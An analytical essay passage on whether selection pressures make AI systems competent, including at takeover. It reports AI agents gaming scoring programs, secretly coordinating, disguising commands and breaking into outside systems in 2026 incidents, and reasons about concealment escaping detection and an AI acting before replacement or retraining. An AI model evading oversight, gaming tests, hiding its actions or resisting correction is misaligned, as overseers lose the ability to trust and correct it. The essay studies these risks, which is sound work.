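The zebra mussel is weaker evidence than it seems. Ballast tanks also carried species that died on arrival, but people notice the invaders that succeed. The Great Lakes were new to the mussels, but like European lakes, they had fresh water, plankton and hard surfaces to cling to.

Extinction is a harder test of selected competence. More than 99 per cent of the species that have ever lived are probably extinct. Lehman and colleagues themselves mention the trilobites, which flourished for over 200 million years before dying out. They attribute the extinction to better-adapted predators such as early jawed fish. If surviving past surprises prepared a lineage for future ones, old lineages should be less likely to die out than young ones. But in 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen compared fossil groups and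 found that the risk of extinction stayed roughly the same however long a group had existed. Later studies have found exceptions, so long survival may provide some protection, but there is little fossil evidence that it provides much.

Lehman and colleagues define robustness as an agent's capacity to succeed, or at least to fail gracefully, in a situation it could not have foreseen. They can reply that life as a whole has survived every catastrophe so far, but that is a fact about a whole population and doesn't show that any single agent is robust in this sense.

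Suppose an industry contains 20 kinds of firm, and each kind independently has a 10 per cent chance of having the habit needed to survive an unforeseen crisis. There is an 88 per cent chance that at least one kind survives. If every firm had copied the most successful one beforehand, the industry's chance of survival would be only 10 per cent. Diversity therefore makes the industry more likely to survive without making any firm more competent. But a crisis can reduce that diversity. If two kinds survive and do not diversify, the industry has only a 19 per cent chance of surviving a second, unrelated crisis.

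Selection can make individuals better at handling some kinds of novelty. Mammals quickly learn what to fear, and tend to treat ambiguous signs as dangerous. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* reports that Australian bush rats defend themselves more strongly against an unfamiliar predator if it is closely related to one they know. The paper also suggests that changes within an animal's lifetime favour the ability to learn, whereas very slow changes favour fixed responses. Repeated surprises can therefore select for caution and learning, which help an individual if a new danger resembles an old one or allows a second attempt. They help much less with a decision that is unlike any earlier one and can't be retried, as an AI's first attempt to take power from humans might be.

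Schneider's Meadow has butterflies again. In 2014 Singer and Parmesan found nine groups of caterpillars there, all on the native plant *Collinsia*. The new arrivals probably came from a population about 38 kilometres away that had grown rapidly after a fire in 2012 and still fed on *Collinsia*. The species was never in danger, but the lineage that had switched to plantain probably left no descendants. Plantain still grows in the meadow, so the newcomers could evolve the same dependence on it.

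## What competition selects for among AI systems

Commercial AI models now go through one or two generations a year, compared with one for the butterflies at Schneider's Meadow. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) cites trackers that put the working life of a commercial language model at 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24. If competition can produce competence that nobody knows how to teach, it should do so sooner among AI models than among banks or cotton weavers, especially because developers can copy a model exactly.

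### What competes, and who chooses

Selection acts on several populations of AI systems at once. Model developers compete for customers and investors. Each developer's models compete with rival models and with its own newer ones. Businesses fine-tune models (train them further) for their own work, then keep or drop the results. They also run copies of a model as agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, and stop using the ones that fail. During training, a model produces many different answers, and an automated grader determines which kinds become more common.

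A trait can do well in one of these populations and badly in another. Flattering users might win a model customers but bring lawsuits against its developer. Anyone predicting what competition will favour therefore has to specify what is competing and who is choosing.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, predicts that competition will make the most influential AI agents selfish, even if many developers try to prevent it. He calls an agent selfish if its behaviour helps its design spread at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. He expects AI agents to meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance and differences in fitness.

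In one of Hendrycks's examples, some companies tell their agents never to break the law, while others tell theirs not to get caught. An agent of the second kind may seldom break the law, but it has all the first kind's options and a few more, so it will tend to earn more. Competing companies then copy the approach or lose business. Hendrycks also expects companies to check their agents less as months or years pass without a mistake, much as investors relax after a long calm period. Once AI agents design their own successors, he thinks millions or billions of generations could fit into a human lifetime.

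Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions too. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating, and many breeds are now meek and obedient. They think the important question is who controls reproduction. People decided which model to build after GPT-4, which did not copy itself and compete in the wild until GPT-5 emerged, and people can select against selfishness. Boudry and Friederich would share Hendrycks's fears if AI systems were to "go feral" and copy themselves without supervision.

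Boudry and Friederich also doubt that commercial competition necessarily erodes safety. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and legal settlements over the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy, although critics had predicted that a race to build cheap reactors would make them more dangerous. In both industries, customers, regulators or courts rewarded safety. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate, because engineers know the main ways a reactor can fail, whereas an AI system can fail in many ways and its designers don't fully understand how it works.

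Boudry and Friederich point out that domestic animals are not always safe, since people have bred dogs to fight. Breeders can also select only on what they notice. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin, who wrote that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". A breeder can easily spot a dog that bites, but a developer may never see an agent break a rule if it does so only when nobody is checking. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an agent would already have to be selfish, so its deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. Selection could produce that selfishness only if it grew over many generations without developers noticing and acting against it.

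### How long models last

Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked 62 language models across more than 108,000 papers that cited them and counted the papers that used a model in their research. Use of a typical model rose, peaked and then fell. Models released in 2019 peaked after about four years, and those released in 2023 after about a year and a half. The time a model's use stayed above half its peak fell by 23 per cent with each later year of release, which halves it about every 2.7 years.

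A model's release year was a better predictor of how long it lasted than its size, its design or whether people could download it. Much of the turnover is therefore newer models replacing older ones. Newer models are usually more capable, so users do select for capability, but the improvements come from developers' research and competition then spreads them.

Developers also decide when to retire most commercial models. Anthropic retired all its Claude 3 models between October 2025 and April 2026. OpenAI scheduled GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and several others to shut down on a single day in October 2026. Kim examined thousands of changes to published software in which programmers replaced a retired model. Where they named the replacement, most stayed with the company that had retired their model. Only 8 per cent moved to a different company, and another 16 per cent added a second company's model.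 A developer replacing a model therefore has much the same control as a farmer replacing a herd, as Boudry and Friederich's comparison suggests.

In usage data, model versions change faster than the families they belong to. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek dominated the early months of its records. Newer models, including one of DeepSeek's own, then gained ground, and traffic spread over more models. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) compared 16 families of open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found that five received 87.4 per cent of the requests. Old versions remained in use alongside new ones. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracked computers on which people ran models themselves with a program called Ollama. The most common model changed quickly at first, but from July 2025 one very small model stayed in first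 place.

The ranking of companies changes much more slowly than the ranking of models. In late 2026 the strongest public models came from three developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with the best Chinese models some months behind. Luck has a large effect on which practices spread in a population this small. By Kimura's formula, a practice that starts at one of three companies and gives a 10 per cent advantage per generation has about a 40 per cent chance of spreading to all three, compared with 33 per cent for a practice that gives no advantage.

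Models still turn over far faster than factories. Closures alone would take about 53 years to halve the ratio of weak American plants to strong ones. But shorter generations do not speed up adaptation to rare events. In the earlier example, a crisis struck 2 per cent of firms per decade, and a habit that helped firms survive it took about 4,600 years to spread from 1 per cent of firms to half. Suppose AI models faced the same crisis equally often and had two generations a year. The crisis would then strike only 0.1 per cent of models per generation, so the selection coefficient would fall from 0.01 to 0.0005. The habit would need about 9,200 generations to spread as far, which is again 4,600 years. Hendrycks's billions of generations would speed up selection only for traits that matter in most of those generations.

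Models do have one advantage over firms in that they encounter more situations. If people have a billion conversations a day with a model, a problem that arises once in a million conversations will arise a thousand times a day. The developer can then learn from it quickly if someone notices it. But wars and financial crises do not become more frequent when more copies of a model are running.

### What buyers and users reward

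Buyers can judge some traits almost at once. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes a report by the Republican chairs of two congressional committees. The report found that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, effective and easy to customise. The chairs were concerned about security, which buyers cannot test quickly, and warned that removing the models later would take years.

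Many buyers also look at public rankings. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Shivalika Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions there before it released Llama 4. A company that does this can choose to publish only the best score. If all 27 versions were equally good and luck gave their scores a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would typically be about 20 points too high. The paper also found that training on data from the site could more than double a model's win rate on a similar test. The site's operators disputed several of the findings.

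User approval is another quick signal. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update three days later because the model flattered people and encouraged their doubts and anger. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward, which had been holding flattery in check. People who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead even though some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

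Batu El and James Zou studied competition for an audience more directly in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). Two small open-weight models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. A third model played an audience of 20 people with different backgrounds, who chose between rival versions. El and Zou trained the writers on the winning versions, and in some runs on the audience's comments as well. They highlight these results:

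| Task | Gain with the audience | Change in content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

These increases are relative, so even the largest may have started from few cases, and real customers may be harder to fool than simulated ones. But the writers had instructions to stay truthful throughout. Deceptive messages evidently won slightly more often, and training reinforced whatever the winning messages had in common.

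Buyers seem to care less about accuracy than one might expect. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models give a wrong answer, instead of admitting ignorance, when they cannot answer a question correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. A month later, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which the firm still ranked second overall.

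If buyers strongly preferred models that admit ignorance, such large differences between leading models should not last. But these rates don't measure how much each model knows. Suppose one model can answer 80 per cent of questions and guesses on 59 per cent of the rest, while another can answer 50 per cent and guesses on 11 per cent of the rest. The first gives wrong answers to about 12 per cent of all questions and the second to 5.5 per cent, so a fivefold difference in guessing becomes a twofold difference in errors. Some buyers would reasonably choose the first. Two months of results also cannot show whether models that guess often are losing customers. The figures are consistent with weak selection for accuracy, but also with buyers wanting different things.

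Many tests make the problem worse by counting only correct answers. On such a test, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right raises a model's expected score, while "I don't know" adds nothing.

### Selection inside a training run

Training a model with rewards is individual learning, but the model's possible answers also form a population. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows that the Price equation describes how this population changes. Each member is a question paired with an answer, and its fitness is the factor by which a training step changes the probability of that pair. For traits visible in the text, the equation's transmission term is zero, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model produces it.

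Soubki and colleagues tested this by training a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question included a suggested answer from another person, and the grader rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion too. Suggestions that were right 10 or 25 per cent of the time, no better than chance with four options, had almost no effect by the end of training. Agreement spread in the first group because it often coincided with being right, even though the grader never rewarded agreement itself.

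They call this hitchhiking and compare it with an experiment by the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev, who began breeding silver foxes for tameness in 1959. Within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. This result weakens the reassurance that Boudry and Friederich draw from domestic animals, because breeders who control every mating can still get traits they did not choose.

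Attention to the grader could accompany success on almost any task. It is also hard to detect, because whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to please the grader behaves the same as one that tries to do what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

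Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. With a version from early in the run, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke the promise 40 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for the other copy. With a version from late in the run, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

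This partly meets Boudry and Friederich's demand for an account of how an unwanted trait could build up unnoticed. Developers who look only at scores cannot select against a tendency that produces good scores. But siding with a grader is not selfishness in Boudry and Friederich's sense, which requires an agent to value its own survival. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that would do as well as possible under this kind of selection, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

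The effect may also depend on the training. The blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, whose developers publish versions from before and after training with rewards, and did not find the effect.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several models and training set-ups. One such pressure could be the variety of the training tasks. Suppose a developer trains a model for 10,000 steps. If every step uses the same kind of task, all 10,000 can reinforce a trick that works only on that kind. If the developer splits the steps evenly among 100 kinds of task, only 100 steps can reinforce each such trick, but all 10,000 can still reinforce general habits such as planning ahead,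 checking one's work, and working out what the grader checks. Variety may therefore strengthen both general competence and attention to the grader.

Such traits may outlast the model they arose in, because developers often train new models on older models' answers. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* cites experiments in which a student model acquired its teacher's intentions even though researchers had removed every example of the teacher acting on them. Developers who filter out bad behaviour may still pass on the tendency behind it.

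### Whether late harms reach the developer

OpenAI learned within days that an update had made ChatGPT flatter users, because users could see it happening. Developers learn about slower harms mainly through lawsuits. Tech Policy Press reports in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that eight state attorneys general sued the company in October 2026, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had encouraged delusions.

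Such cases can outlast the models involved. According to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of claims over pirated books received final approval in July 2026. Anthropic had downloaded the books in 2021 and 2022, and by the time of the approval it had retired even its Claude 3 models. The company paid and can learn from the case, but the settlement had no effect on which of those models survived.

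Incident reports should arrive sooner. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours from January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, which is roughly $1 million every ten minutes. A fine of this size will not decide which companies survive, but the reports may help all of them learn.

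Customers do not seem quick to punish developers either. In Kim's data, 7 per cent of programmers switched to another company, both among those who reported that the retired model had broken their software and among those who did not. Kim also found 85 projects that had gone through at least two retirements. They made 73 per cent of their changes after the shutdown date both the first time and on later occasions, although on later occasions they acted sooner after the shutdown. People might react more strongly to a model that gave them bad advice, but they would first have to recognise the advice as bad, and the results of a poor strategy may look like bad luck. Air crashes, by contrast, are sudden and public, and investigators can usually establish their cause.

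Suppose a company asks an AI agent in 2026 whether to enter a new market, and finds out in 2031 that the answer was wrong. If the developer releases one or two generations a year, it will have replaced the model five to ten times by then. Selection could still act on things that last five years, such as the developer's training methods or the developer itself. But very few developers compete at the frontier, and one customer's bad decision hardly affects their sales.

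Strategic judgement might instead spread by hitchhiking. If answers that show good planning are also more often correct, rewarding correct answers will improve planning, just as it spread agreement in the arithmetic experiment. By the formula for selection on a score, with a correlation of 0.3, raising the rewarded skill by two standard deviations would raise strategic judgement by 0.6 standard deviations. The correlation may not last, however. Soubki and colleagues also tracked 15 internal features of a model while they trained it on arithmetic word problems. Features that correlated with correct answers at the start generally grew stronger but levelled off after three to five of the 20 updates, while the model's answers kept improving.

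## Whether selection can prepare an AI for a first takeover attempt

A takeover attempt here means an effort by one or more AI systems to gain control over people that people could not later reverse. An AI making such an attempt would have to predict how people and other AI systems would respond, and decide whether to act now or wait. Whether any AI will want to do this is a separate question from whether it would be good at it.

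A first takeover attempt would probably be a one-shot decision, meaning that failure would rule out a second try by the same agent or population. Some decisions are one-shot for an individual but not for its population. A Pacific salmon breeds once and then dies, yet selection has shaped how salmon breed because so many of them have bred. An AI whose attempt failed would probably not get another chance, but other AIs might. Selection could improve AIs' skill at takeover only if there were many attempts and the AIs that did better left more descendants or copies.

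### Nothing to copy

No AI has taken over, so later models have no successful attempt to inherit from or imitate. Even when there are successes to copy, selection is slow for decisions that are rarely made. A first successful takeover would not start this selection either, because the AI that succeeded could stop its rivals from trying.

Failed takeover attempts would produce some selection, but mostly against attempting takeover at all. Suppose people notice every failed attempt and shut down the AI responsible. An AI with a 1 per cent chance of success then has a 99 per cent chance of being shut down, and one that is five times as likely to succeed still has a 95 per cent chance, while an AI that never tries avoids this risk. Developers also train later versions not to repeat misbehaviour they have noticed, which would discourage skilled and clumsy attempts alike.

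An AI might still become competent at takeover indirectly, through skills that people select for other purposes, through repeated smaller attempts, or by studying what humans have done.

### Skills from ordinary work

Takeover would probably require skill at hacking, persuading people and running organisations. Like the anoles' toepads, these skills have everyday uses, and customers pay for all of them. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledges that the model's ability in software engineering and cybersecurity also makes it better at working around restrictions.

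These skills differ in how quickly an AI can learn whether it has done well. An attempt to get into a computer system often succeeds or fails within minutes, and developers can set millions of such tasks. A sales pitch gets a response within days. A plan for running a large organisation may take years to fail, so that skill should develop more slowly.

An AI would also have to combine the skills. If a plan has ten steps and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of working, the whole plan has about a 35 per cent chance of working. Ordinary work lets an AI practise long plans, but seldom against people and other AIs who are trying to stop it. It gives even less practice at judging when such a plan is ready.

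### The security incidents of 2026

Smaller attempts to escape human control have already happened. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests at OpenAI found a way to exchange messages. Cotra (2026), one of the outside investigators, reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a general way to cheat on the tests within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it.

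The agents were trying to pass a test, not take power, but they evaded controls, divided up work and broke into other organisations' systems, all of which a takeover might involve. Cotra thinks the incident was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full takeover. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) suggests that the secret communication grew out of training in which agents were allowed to work together. So a skill that developers had rewarded for ordinary work carried over to something they had forbidden.

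In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given them access. Each model worked alone, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

Training had made the problem at OpenAI worse before anyone noticed it. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and found that training had reinforced attempts to find hidden files and probe the limits of the test environment, which became more common during the run. One of OpenAI's teams saw warning signs in late May, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company learned of the break-in only about a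 week after it happened. Anthropic didn't discover one of its cases, from January, until August. Until developers discover a failure, they can't train against it and may keep rewarding the habits behind it.

After the incidents, both companies changed their training or testing. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Anthropic simulated its most serious incident. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved, took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of the simulated runs, compared with 31 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. In another test, Mythos 5 tried to leave its restricted workspace in 59 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in none.

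These falls suggest that training is producing more restraint, though the first comparison is weaker evidence because Mythos 5 may have been unusually bad. Two older models, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, took severely harmful actions in only 21 and 22 per cent of runs. The newer models did harm only when they stated, correctly, that the situation was fake, so Anthropic is cautious about predicting how they would behave in a real one.

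Training could also select for concealment. Suppose 99 per cent of rule-breaking by a developer's models is open and 1 per cent is hidden. In each round of training, the developer finds and eliminates 90 per cent of the open cases but only 10 per cent of the hidden ones. After two rounds, rule-breaking has fallen by 98 per cent, but 45 per cent of what remains is hidden. A developer that sees detected misbehaviour fall therefore cannot tell from that alone whether its models have learned to follow the rules or to hide their violations.

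AI agents already behave in ways that could help them avoid detection. Cotra reports that agents at OpenAI had disguised some of the commands they ran in about 7 per cent of the records the investigators studied. The agents were trying to fool the scoring program, but the same trick could mislead a person reading the records. Models can also escape detection without intending to. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions in the original incident, because the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the program flagged about half of the actions.

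No published result shows that training since the incidents has made models more secretive. Anthropic found that its recent models were less prone to the biased reasoning behind its incidents, but that training may have had little to do with the improvement. Anthropic had not been tracking the tendency before its investigation and could not attribute the improvement to a single cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a proposal by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR wants outside investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether developers' remedies address the cause.

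If training did select for concealment, AIs would get better at one part of a takeover. They would still have no experience of the later parts, such as keeping control once governments and armed forces respond, because none of these incidents came close to that stage.

### What coups and wars can teach

An AI can learn without selection from thousands of human attempts to seize power by reading about them. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010. They classed 227 of these, almost half, as successful because the plotters held power for at least seven days.

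A typical plot may still have less than an even chance, because plotters tend to act when they expect to win, and many plots that collapse early leave no public record. These missing cases make success look easier than it is, as do the failed firms that managers never see.

Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* (2014) explains why even experienced officers find coups hard to judge. Most soldiers want to avoid fighting each other and to be on the winning side, so they support whichever side they expect the others to support. Plotters need to know what other officers believe about one another and to make victory look certain, often by taking over a radio station. In Ghana in 1967, a lieutenant with about 120 men captured the national broadcaster and nearly brought down the government. An AI would face a similar problem with other AIs and with people, because asking them in advance which side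 they would take could expose the plan.

Most coup plotters get only one attempt, but they can learn from earlier coups by other people. Officers in a country with frequent coups may have served under people who carried one out, and can copy what worked. They also take over an existing state, whose officials will mostly keep working for whoever is in charge. An AI would have to work out for itself how much of this applied to its own case.

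In Kenneth Waltz's account of competition between states, much of the learning comes from imitation. *Theory of International Politics* (1979) compares states to firms in a market and argues that those that fail to match their competitors put themselves in danger. A state defeated in war can disappear, but Waltz noted that states die much less often than firms, and he expected them to adopt the military innovations of the strongest states.

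Tanisha Fazal's *State Death* (2007) counted 207 states that existed at some point since 1816 and found that 66 had died, 50 of them through violence. That is about one violent death every four years worldwide, and hardly any came after 1945. States that lay between two rivals were especially likely to die, however well they were governed. If war has made states more competent, it has probably done so mainly because fear of it led governments to learn from each other.

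### The most overconfident AI goes first

If several AIs are considering a takeover, the first to try is likely to be one that overestimates its chances. Auction bidders face the same problem, known as the winner's curse. When several companies bid on an oil field based on their own estimates of its value, the winner is often the company that overestimated the most.

Suppose 20 AIs each have a true 5 per cent chance of success and each estimates that chance independently. Their estimates are right on average when expressed as log-odds of success against failure. A 5 per cent chance has log-odds of −2.94. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of 20 is typically about 1.87 standard deviations above the average. With a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, the most confident AI's estimate is

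−2.94 + 1.87 × 1 = −1.07

which corresponds to a probability of about 25 per cent. With a standard deviation of 2, it is about 69 per cent. The typical AI's estimate is still 5 per cent in both cases.

The effect grows with the number of AIs:

| Number of AIs | Most confident estimate, errors of 1 | Most confident estimate, errors of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11% | 22% |
| 20 | 25% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 57% | 97% |

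Suppose each AI attempts a takeover as soon as it thinks it is more likely than not to succeed. With the larger errors, there is a 77 per cent chance that at least one of the 20 will try, and any that does still has a 95 per cent chance of failing. With the smaller errors, there is about a 3 per cent chance that any of them will try.

The blogger titotal (2024), in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, simulated a similar effect on timing. The simulated AIs need ten years to prepare an attack that would probably succeed, and their guesses about the time required average ten years, with a standard deviation of two. With 1,000 AIs, the first attack usually comes after about four years, and with ten it most often comes after about seven and a half. With three, the chance that none attacks too early is only one in eight. titotal also simulated AIs that arrive over five years, with later ones more capable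 and better at judging their readiness. The first attack then typically came from an early model that was more than seven years short of being ready. titotal concludes that people would probably get warnings from failed attacks before facing an AI that could win.

### How well AIs know their own limits

Current models make larger errors than the example assumes, mostly in the same direction. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list unsolved mathematical problems it had at least a 50 per cent chance of solving. They kept the 87 problems that were clearly stated and still open. The model's average estimate of its chance of success was 62 per cent, but it solved only 9 of them, or 10 per cent.

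Part of this gap probably comes from the winner's curse. A model that picks the problems on which it feels most confident will pick many on which it is overconfident. Similarly, the AI that feels readiest for a takeover may be the one with the largest error. The model could partly tell which problems were easier. It solved 24 per cent of those to which it had given at least a 75 per cent chance, and 7 per cent of the rest. An AI might likewise recognise the best of several takeover plans and still greatly overestimate its chance of working. The gap between 10 and 62 per cent is about 2.6 in log-odds. An error that large would make a 5 per cent chance of takeover look like 42 per cent, even to an AI no more confident than the others.

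Overconfidence also appears in more routine work. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked models to predict their success at tasks such as configuring software. GLM-5.2, a strong open-weight model, overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, and two small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), a model halfway through long online research tasks put its chance of success at 77 per cent on average, but succeeded 31 per cent of the time. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that one of Google's Gemini models was overconfident even after it had finished working on its tasks. It predicted 77 per cent success but succeeded on 22 per cent.

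### Why the first attempt might be more competent

Competition might remove badly calibrated AIs before they could attempt a takeover. An AI that overestimates itself should lose money for its users, who would then switch to another. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether models learn from such losses. It offered each model a series of coding jobs, each of which the model had a 50 per cent chance of completing. Success paid $1 and failure cost $1. All the models overestimated their chances. After some failures, several became choosier and earned more, but others kept accepting nearly every job.

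The models chose sensibly given what they believed, so their losses came from mistaken beliefs. Barkan and colleagues also found that newer and larger models were not generally better at predicting their own success, although Claude models were improving. Such feedback should improve an AI's judgement about coding jobs. It is uncertain whether the improvement would extend to takeover, because an AI that is well calibrated on tasks it has tried can still be badly wrong about one it has not tried.

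AIs may also share their errors, especially if they are copies of one model. Suppose the 20 AIs have errors with a standard deviation of 2, but three-quarters of the variance is common to all of them. The most confident AI then typically believes it has a 25 per cent chance of success, instead of 69 per cent. However, in about one case in six, the common error would make even the typical AI believe its chance was 23 per cent or more, and several might try at once. Similarly, in the OpenAI incident, many agents shared a false belief about how the scoring program worked, and for days they kept attacking systems that could not improve their scores.

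A capable AI could also correct for the winner's curse. If none of its rivals has tried, it can infer that they are probably less confident. In the first example, an AI that believed it had a 69 per cent chance could correct its estimate to 5 per cent if it knew that it was the most confident of 20 and that the errors had a standard deviation of 2. But if it thought the standard deviation was only 0.5, it would correct its estimate only to 46 per cent. An AI that is overconfident about takeover may well also underestimate the size of its errors.

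A cautious AI might wait until it was stronger. Suppose a takeover attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success today and would have a 20 per cent chance in a year. Waiting is better if the AI has more than a one in four chance of still being able to act by then. Commercial models are often in use for less than a year, so an AI that expected its developer to replace it, or retrain it with different goals, might prefer a poor chance now. A rival AI with other goals would add to the pressure to act early. These pressures would weaken if the AI expected its successors to share its goals.

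Good security could make the first serious attempt more dangerous by stopping the clumsy ones. If developers blocked every early attempt without finding out what caused it, the first one to get through might come from an AI much more capable than titotal's early attackers.

### The defenders' first try

People defending against an AI takeover have never faced one either. Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, says their first critical try comes when AIs first become able to disempower humanity if they choose to. From then on, people's safety depends on what the AIs want, and people may not know that AIs have become this capable.

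A single AI might reach this position, or doing so might require a group that could coordinate. Carlsmith thinks the world should try to ensure that no single AI ever has this much power. He expects this to be harder to ensure for groups of AIs, because people may need some powerful AIs to restrain others. AIs could also disempower people without coordinating, if many of them sought power within a short enough period. If they did so over a longer period, people would have more time to notice and correct each case.

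Carlsmith points out that having only one try does not make failure likely. Someone who drank poisoned bottled water could not learn from the mistake, but bottled water is almost never poisoned. People also sometimes succeed at complicated things on the first try. The first Moon landing worked because engineers had practised in safer conditions that were similar enough to the real ones. Safer tests of an AI may not be similar enough, because an AI that hides its aims may behave well until it has the power to act on them.

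Yudkowsky made a similar argument in *AGI Ruin* and returned to it in 2026, when he suggested that "irretrievability" might be a clearer name for the problem. One of his examples is Viking 1, a NASA lander on Mars that engineers could repair by radio. In 1982 they sent it new software to protect its battery. The update overwrote the instructions for pointing the antenna, and they never regained contact. Anyone who relies on fixing an AI later runs a similar risk, since a mistake may destroy the means of fixing it.

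Critics replied that developers can learn a great deal from experiments on weaker AIs and from failures that people survive. Yudkowsky agrees that they can learn something, but doubts that it will be enough. The disagreement is mostly about how well lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. Another reply was that both sides in a war get only one try. France had only one chance to stop the German invasion of 1940, but Germany's plan to attack through the Ardennes forest was also an untested gamble, and it worked.

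The lack of selection for takeover skill leaves both sides unpractised, so it is not a reason to expect the AI to lose. The result depends on which side does less badly. The winner's curse also affects both sides. Suppose five companies are deciding whether to release equally dangerous models, each with a true 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, the most optimistic company will typically put the risk at about 7 per cent, and it may well be the first to release.

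Learning from failed attempts could favour the defenders. If 20 AIs made independent attempts with a 5 per cent chance each, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. If the first failure led people to improve their defences enough to cut each later chance to 0.5 per cent, the overall chance would fall to about 14 per cent. People would have to recognise the failure as a takeover attempt and respond before the next one. At OpenAI, about six weeks passed between the first warning signs and the attack on Hugging Face, and those responsible for responding did not yet know what the signs meant.
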